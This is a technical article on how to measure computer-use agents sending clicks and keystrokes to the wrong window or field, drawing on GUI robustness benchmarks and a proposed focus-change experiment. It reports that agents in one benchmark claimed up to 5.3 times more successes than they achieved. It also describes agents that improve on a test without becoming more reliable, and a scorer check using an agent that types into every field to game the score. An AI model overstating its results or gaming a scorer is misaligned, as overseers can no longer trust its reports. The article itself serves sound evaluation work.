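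Comparing the steps an agent takes is more informative but harder to interpret. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RealGUINoise*, ran agents on clean and disturbed versions of the same tasks. They counted the steps one would have to substitute (S), delete (D) or insert (I) to turn one run into the other, and divided by the number of steps in the clean run, N:

action difference rate = (S + D + I) / N

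Among pairs in which both runs succeeded, the difference rate still averaged 0.81, or about eight changes for every ten steps. The disturbance probably does not explain all of these changes, since two runs without it would also differ. A detour can also be the right response to a dialog. The agent with the highest success rate under disturbance had the highest difference rate, 1.34.

Measuring misdirected input therefore takes several figures.

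| Measure | Calculation |
|---|---|
| Misdirected inputs per opportunity | Inputs that reached the wrong window, element or mode, divided by the occasions when this could have happened |
| Share noticed | Misdirected inputs the agent recognises as errors, divided by all misdirected inputs |
| Steps to recovery | Steps from the error until the agent has undone it and resumed the task |
| Lasting side effects | Runs that end with a change nobody asked for, divided by all runs |
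| False alarms | Correct inputs that a check blocks or questions, divided by all correct inputs |
| Added time | Extra seconds per action and per task |

Testers should count opportunities for misdirected input based on the situation, regardless of what the agent does. An opportunity arises when the task calls for an input that would have a different effect in the actual state than in the state the agent could mistake it for. If a dialog has taken the focus and the agent closes it before typing, that counts as one opportunity and no error. An agent that gives up also makes no error, so testers still need to report the success rate as well.

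### Deciding what counts as an error

Sellen and colleagues could score mode errors in their text-editing experiment from the keystrokes alone, because participants inserted only the text "errorerror", and none of its letters was a command. Typing any part of that text in navigation mode showed that the participant had tried to insert text in the wrong mode, and typing h, j, k, l or a space in insert mode showed that the participant had tried to navigate. The researchers also counted neighbouring keys when the context suggested that a finger had slipped.

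A test of agents can use the same method. If "Dana Reed" belongs in one field and appears nowhere else in the task, finding those letters in another field shows that the agent typed them in the wrong place.

Sellen and colleagues analysed the results twice, with a "liberal" count that included unnecessary presses of Escape and a "conservative" count that excluded them. They did this because such a press could be an error or a precaution. The choice of count affected only the keyboard conditions, mostly for experts. For an agent, a liberal count might include clicking a field that already has focus or pressing Escape when no dialog is open. If a design change lowers only the liberal count, the agent may have become more certain of the interface's state without sending less input to the wrong place.

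Participants sometimes pressed a key just before they pressed or released the pedal. When the two actions were less than 200 milliseconds apart, Sellen and colleagues recorded a synchronisation error instead of a mode error, because the person apparently knew the mode but had mistimed the movement.

The 200-millisecond limit is too short for an agent's whole cycle, which often takes several seconds. A tester can instead record whether the state changed before or after the agent's last screenshot. The limit could still be useful for changes just before the input arrives, which even a last-moment check may run too early to detect.

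Behaviour alone does not show whether an error was mode confusion, as Plum and Shi argue about drivers, so the tester also needs evidence of what the agent believed. But asking the agent about its belief can change that belief, as Sarter and Woods warned about pilots.

With an agent, a tester can avoid this by copying the run and asking the copy which element has the focus. The original continues without the question in its context. In a related method, Bonacci and colleagues reconstruct a recorded step, ask a model to predict the next observation, and compare the prediction with what happened. If a dialog has the focus and the model predicts that "Dana Reed" will appear in the name field, the model is wrong about the state or about what typing will do in it.

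### What existing tests record

WindowsWorld, the benchmark in which an agent pasted data back into Excel, scores partial progress. Its 181 tasks average five intermediate checkpoints each, and the score is the share of checkpoints the agent passes. Li and colleagues removed requirements to perform a particular action, such as clicking a certain button, and kept those about the resulting state, such as whether a file is open, so an agent can take any valid route. But checkpoints list what should happen, so they would show that the Word document lacked the data, but not necessarily that the agent had overwritten part of the spreadsheet.

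GUI-RobustEval, by Bu and colleagues, measures whether agents notice an earlier mistake and recover from it. Experts took a set of failed runs, found the step where each went wrong, and corrected any unrelated mistakes before it. In each of the 1,216 cases, the software restores the computer, replays a run through the mistake, and sometimes a few steps past it, and then lets the agent being tested take over. The table shows results for some of the agents.

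| Agent | Noticed the mistake on taking over | Completed the task, taking over one step later | Completed the task, taking over five steps later |
|---|---|---|---|
| GUI-Owl-7B | 5.9% | 15.6% | 10.4% |
| GPT-5.1 | 33.9% | 16.5% | 11.2% |
| Jedi-7B with GPT-5.1 | 34.6% | 44.2% | 29.1% |
| OpenCUA-32B | 50.3% | 37.2% | 25.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 65.4% | 46.1% | 33.5% |

With Jedi, a separate model that locates targets on the screen, GPT-5.1 completed more than twice as many tasks as it did alone, but it noticed about the same number of mistakes. Noticing an error and recovering from it are different abilities, so a test should report both.

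The test is only partly suited to studying misdirected input, because most of its 11 error types have other causes, such as a bad plan. Bu and colleagues also switched off notifications and automatic updates so that they could replay each run exactly, which removed many of the changes that divert input in ordinary use.

Bonacci and colleagues test the tool layer instead of the agent. They built small programs solely to show whether an action reached its target. The test software must detect the change in the program itself rather than rely on Cua Driver's report of success. If the driver does not support an action, the test software must show that the driver refused it without taking the focus, reordering the windows or moving the user's pointer. More than 500 such checks cover Windows, macOS and several Linux desktops.

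This is the right standard of proof for where an input went. A test of agents could combine these programs, which record what received each input, with tasks where the agent has to decide what to do.

### Benchmarks that interrupt the agent

Several recent benchmarks add dialogs and other disturbances to ordinary tasks. Besides D-GARA and RealGUINoise, they include *AgentHijack* (Sun, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which uses desktop tasks from OSWorld, and *StressWeb* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which uses specially built websites.

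| Benchmark | Tasks | Disturbances | Example result |
|---|---|---|---|
| D-GARA, by Chen and colleagues | 152 on Android | Permission requests, battery and network warnings, update prompts, crashes | Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 80.3% to 68.4% of tasks |
| StressWeb, by Bai and colleagues | 149 on the web | Pop-ups, failed actions, changed layouts and click rules | With pop-ups, eight models fell from about 54% to 43% of checkpoints on average |
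| AgentHijack, by Sun and colleagues | 369 on a desktop, each with nine disturbances | Pop-ups, overlapping or minimised windows, stray clicks | With pop-ups, UI-TARS-1.5-7B fell from 24.2% to 10.3% of tasks |
| RealGUINoise, by Wu and colleagues | 172 on the web and 35 on phones | 42 types, including calls, banners and invisible overlays | Seven agents lost between 13.8% and 78.6% of their original success |

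None of these benchmarks appears to report how many clicks or keystrokes reached the wrong element, but their designs are useful for building a test that does.

StressWeb comes closest to deliberately introducing a mode change. In one version of its websites, certain controls that normally need one click need a double click, and a single click only selects them. The models passed 26.2% of checkpoints on average under this rule. When the page explained the rule in writing, they passed 31.3%, recovering only about five of the 28 percentage points they had lost. People passed every checkpoint with either version, in fewer than eight steps on average.

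The agents also overestimated their success, in the worst case claiming 5.3 times as many successes as they achieved. A test therefore can't rely on an agent's own report as evidence of whether the agent noticed an error.

D-GARA shows that an agent's success can depend heavily on a dialog's design. Many of its dialogs offer a choice such as "Install Now" or "Close", and agents usually chose "Close". When Chen and colleagues left only the more demanding option, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's success on tasks it could do without interruption fell from 96.2% to 41.3%, and AgentCPM-GUI-8B's fell from 82.4% to 9.3%. Agents may cope with ordinary dialogs because they know which button dismisses them, not because they keep track of the state behind them.

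One D-GARA run also contains a clear mode error. GPT-4o had typed a search term when the app crashed. It reopened the app, returned to the search page and clicked the search button, but the field now contained a recommended term instead of the one it had typed. Chen and colleagues attribute the error to the record of earlier actions in the model's prompt, which no longer matched the screen.

D-GARA adds the dialog and then takes a new screenshot for the agent, so the agent's screenshot is always up to date. The benchmark therefore does not test what happens when a dialog appears while the agent is deciding.

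The results also show how much runs vary. Gemini 2.5 Flash's percentages correspond to 122 tasks completed without an interruption and 104 with one. The agent completed only 90 tasks both ways, so it completed 14 only when the software interrupted it. Interruptions are unlikely to have helped that often. Much of the difference between any two runs may be chance, so testers should repeat each condition several times.

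AgentHijack illustrates a different statistical problem, since a disturbance can hardly lower the success rate of an agent that already fails nearly every task. Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed 4.2% of its tasks without disturbances and 1.4% with pop-ups, so the test reveals little about the effect of the disturbance. Sun and colleagues observed agents acting in the wrong window when several were open, but their scores count only final success.

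RealGUINoise includes an invisible frame that lies over a web page and intercepts clicks, much like the transparent window in the WhatsApp case. Its safety score is the share of runs without an unsafe action or consequence. The score fell from 98.6% on clean pages to 78.6% on disturbed ones for Claude's computer use agent, and from 100% to 54.3% for the phone agent AppAgent. It covers some side effects that a success rate would miss, but risky choices also lower it, even when the input went where the agent intended.

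A language model assigns the safety score. In a pilot study it agreed with people 97.2% of the time, which is good for most purposes. But the 2.8% disagreement rate is larger than the 2-percentage-point effect of a design change that reduces misdirected input from 4% to 2%. To measure errors this rare, one needs to record directly where each input went.

### One experiment

Suppose a tester wants to know which design changes help ensure that an agent types "Dana Reed" into the name field of a contacts program. The tester builds a version of the program that records every event it receives. Each run starts from the same saved state with the same instruction. In the control condition, the keyboard focus stays in the name field. In the others, the program moves the focus to a notes field before the text arrives.

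The planted change moves the focus to the notes field and has two versions. In the visible version, the program draws the text cursor and highlighting there as usual. In the hidden version, it draws neither. Typing has the same effect in both, so a difference in errors should come from what the agent can see.

The test also varies whether the focus moves before or after the screenshot on which the agent bases its typing. That screenshot must come between the click and the typing, so the agent is not allowed to send both in one batch.

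The tester then runs the baseline agent under all five conditions and repeats the runs with each design change added separately, to see which changes work. The table lists predicted rather than measured results, based on how each change operates.

| Design change | Visible, before screenshot | Hidden, before screenshot | Visible, after screenshot | Hidden, after screenshot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
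| Report the focus with each screenshot | Some help | Prevents errors if the agent reads it | No help | No help |
| Compare a second screenshot just before typing | No help | No help | Prevents most errors | No help |
| Check the focus in software just before typing | Prevents nearly all | Prevents nearly all | Prevents nearly all | Prevents nearly all |
| Write directly into the name field | Prevents errors if the program accepts it | Same | Same | Same |
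| Read the field after typing | Detects errors | Detects errors | Detects errors | Detects errors |

Results that differ from the predictions can help explain how the agent behaves. For example, if reporting the focus makes no difference when the focus change is hidden and comes before the screenshot, the agent is probably not using the report.

For each input, the log needs the time of the last screenshot, the time of the planted change, the time the input arrived, the target the agent named, and the window and element that received it. The tester can then classify an input that missed its target as follows:

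1. Replay the input from the same state without the planted change. If it still misses, the cause is a grounding error or a bad plan.
2. If it now reaches the name field, count it as misdirected because of the planted change.
3. Compare the time of the change with the time of the last screenshot. If the change came later, the agent acted on an outdated observation.
4. If the change came earlier, ask a copy of the agent which element has the focus. A wrong answer points to mode confusion. A right answer suggests that the agent had the information but did not use it.

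To find lasting side effects, the tester can put unrelated contacts, drafts and files on the computer and compare them before and after each run. The tester can also use the control condition, which has no planted change, to measure false alarms, added time and the base rate of errors.

A test could also usefully measure an equivalent of Sellen and colleagues' "resume time", the delay before people resumed editing after an interruption. An agent that takes several extra screenshots after a dialog closes may be unsure of the state, even if it makes no error.

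The timing of the planted focus changes matters when a design change slows the agent down. If the focus always moves one second after the screenshot, slow and fast agents face the same number of focus changes. If it moves at random times, a slow agent faces more of them, as it would in ordinary use. The first schedule measures how well a defence handles a focus change, and the second also includes the effect of the defence's delay.

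### How many trials it takes

Let p₁ be the share of opportunities that lead to misdirected input with the baseline agent, and p₂ the share with the design change. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of independent opportunities needed in each group is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

For a fall from 4% to 2%, this gives about 1,140. The number depends heavily on how common the errors are and how much they fall.

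| Fall in misdirected input | Opportunities in each group |
|---|---|
| 40% to 20% | About 80 |
| 10% to 5% | About 430 |
| 4% to 2% | About 1,140 |
| 4% to 3% | About 5,300 |

If a change reduced the rate of misdirected input from 4% to 2%, a benchmark the size of D-GARA, with 152 tasks and one opportunity for the error in each, would produce about six errors before the change and three after it. Chance alone could easily produce that difference.

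Planting mode changes makes errors more common, so a test can be much smaller than it would be without planting. But the figure of 1,140 opportunities applies to only one comparison. To check whether a design change works in each of the four planted conditions, the tester needs enough opportunities in each. Testing five design changes against the same baseline also makes it more likely that at least one will appear to work by chance. A simple correction lowers the significance level for each comparison to 1%, which raises the required number of opportunities to about 1,690.

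Opportunities within one run are not independent, because an agent that loses track of the focus once may do so again. If each run contains m opportunities and ρ is the correlation between their outcomes, the required number grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ

With ten opportunities per run and a correlation of 0.1, the required sample grows by a factor of 1.9. The tester then needs about 2,170 opportunities in each group, or 217 runs instead of 114. Repeating a few tasks many times creates the same problem, because one awkward form can cause most of the errors. Adding more kinds of task usually helps more than adding repetitions.

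If a check raises no false alarms on n independent correct inputs, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at the 95% confidence level. Showing that the rate is below 1% therefore takes about 300 correct inputs without a false alarm.

### Realism and agents tuned to the test

A planted change shows what an agent does when the focus moves unexpectedly, but not how often that happens. To estimate the benefit in ordinary use, a tester needs both. If a change of type i comes before a share qᵢ of inputs, and the agent then misdirects a share eᵢ of those inputs, the overall rate is

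q₁e₁ + q₂e₂ + …

provided only one change happens at a time. The experiment measures e, while q has to come from records of ordinary work.

Suppose a dialog takes the focus before five of every 1,000 text entries, and the agent misdirects 40% of those five. The agent then makes two errors per 1,000 entries, and a check that halves the error rate prevents one of them. If the check also raises a false alarm on 1% of correct entries, it interrupts the agent about ten times for every error it prevents. A test that used only planted dialogs would make the check look much better, because dialogs would take the focus far more often than in normal use.

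Chen and colleagues tried to make D-GARA's mix of interruptions realistic by making over 70% of them network and battery problems, but they do not cite usage records for these proportions. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that StressWeb mostly applies its disturbances one at a time, whereas real ones can coincide. A slow page and an unexpected dialog may together cause errors that neither would cause alone.

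Agents can also improve on a test without becoming more reliable elsewhere. Sun and colleagues trained an agent on 128 tasks sampled from AgentHijack and tested it on the same benchmark. Its success rate with pop-ups rose from 10.3% to 21.5%, but some of this gain may come from familiarity with the tasks or the style of the pop-ups. Bu and colleagues guarded against this by keeping the 20,000 tasks they used to generate training data, and the files those tasks used, out of their tests.

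Besides using separate tasks, a tester running the contacts experiment should keep some kinds of mode change out of development entirely. An agent could learn to click the name field again before every entry, which would prevent many of the planted errors but would not help with a pinyin input method or a transparent window. The tester should also include dialogs in which the obvious button is the wrong one.

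The scoring software needs testing too. Before adding a task to their benchmark, Bonacci and colleagues run one agent that tries to do the task properly and another that tries to earn the score while breaking the rules. The scorer must give the first full credit and penalise the second. In the contacts experiment, the second agent could type "Dana Reed" into every field on the screen, so that the correct field contains the name but so do all the others.
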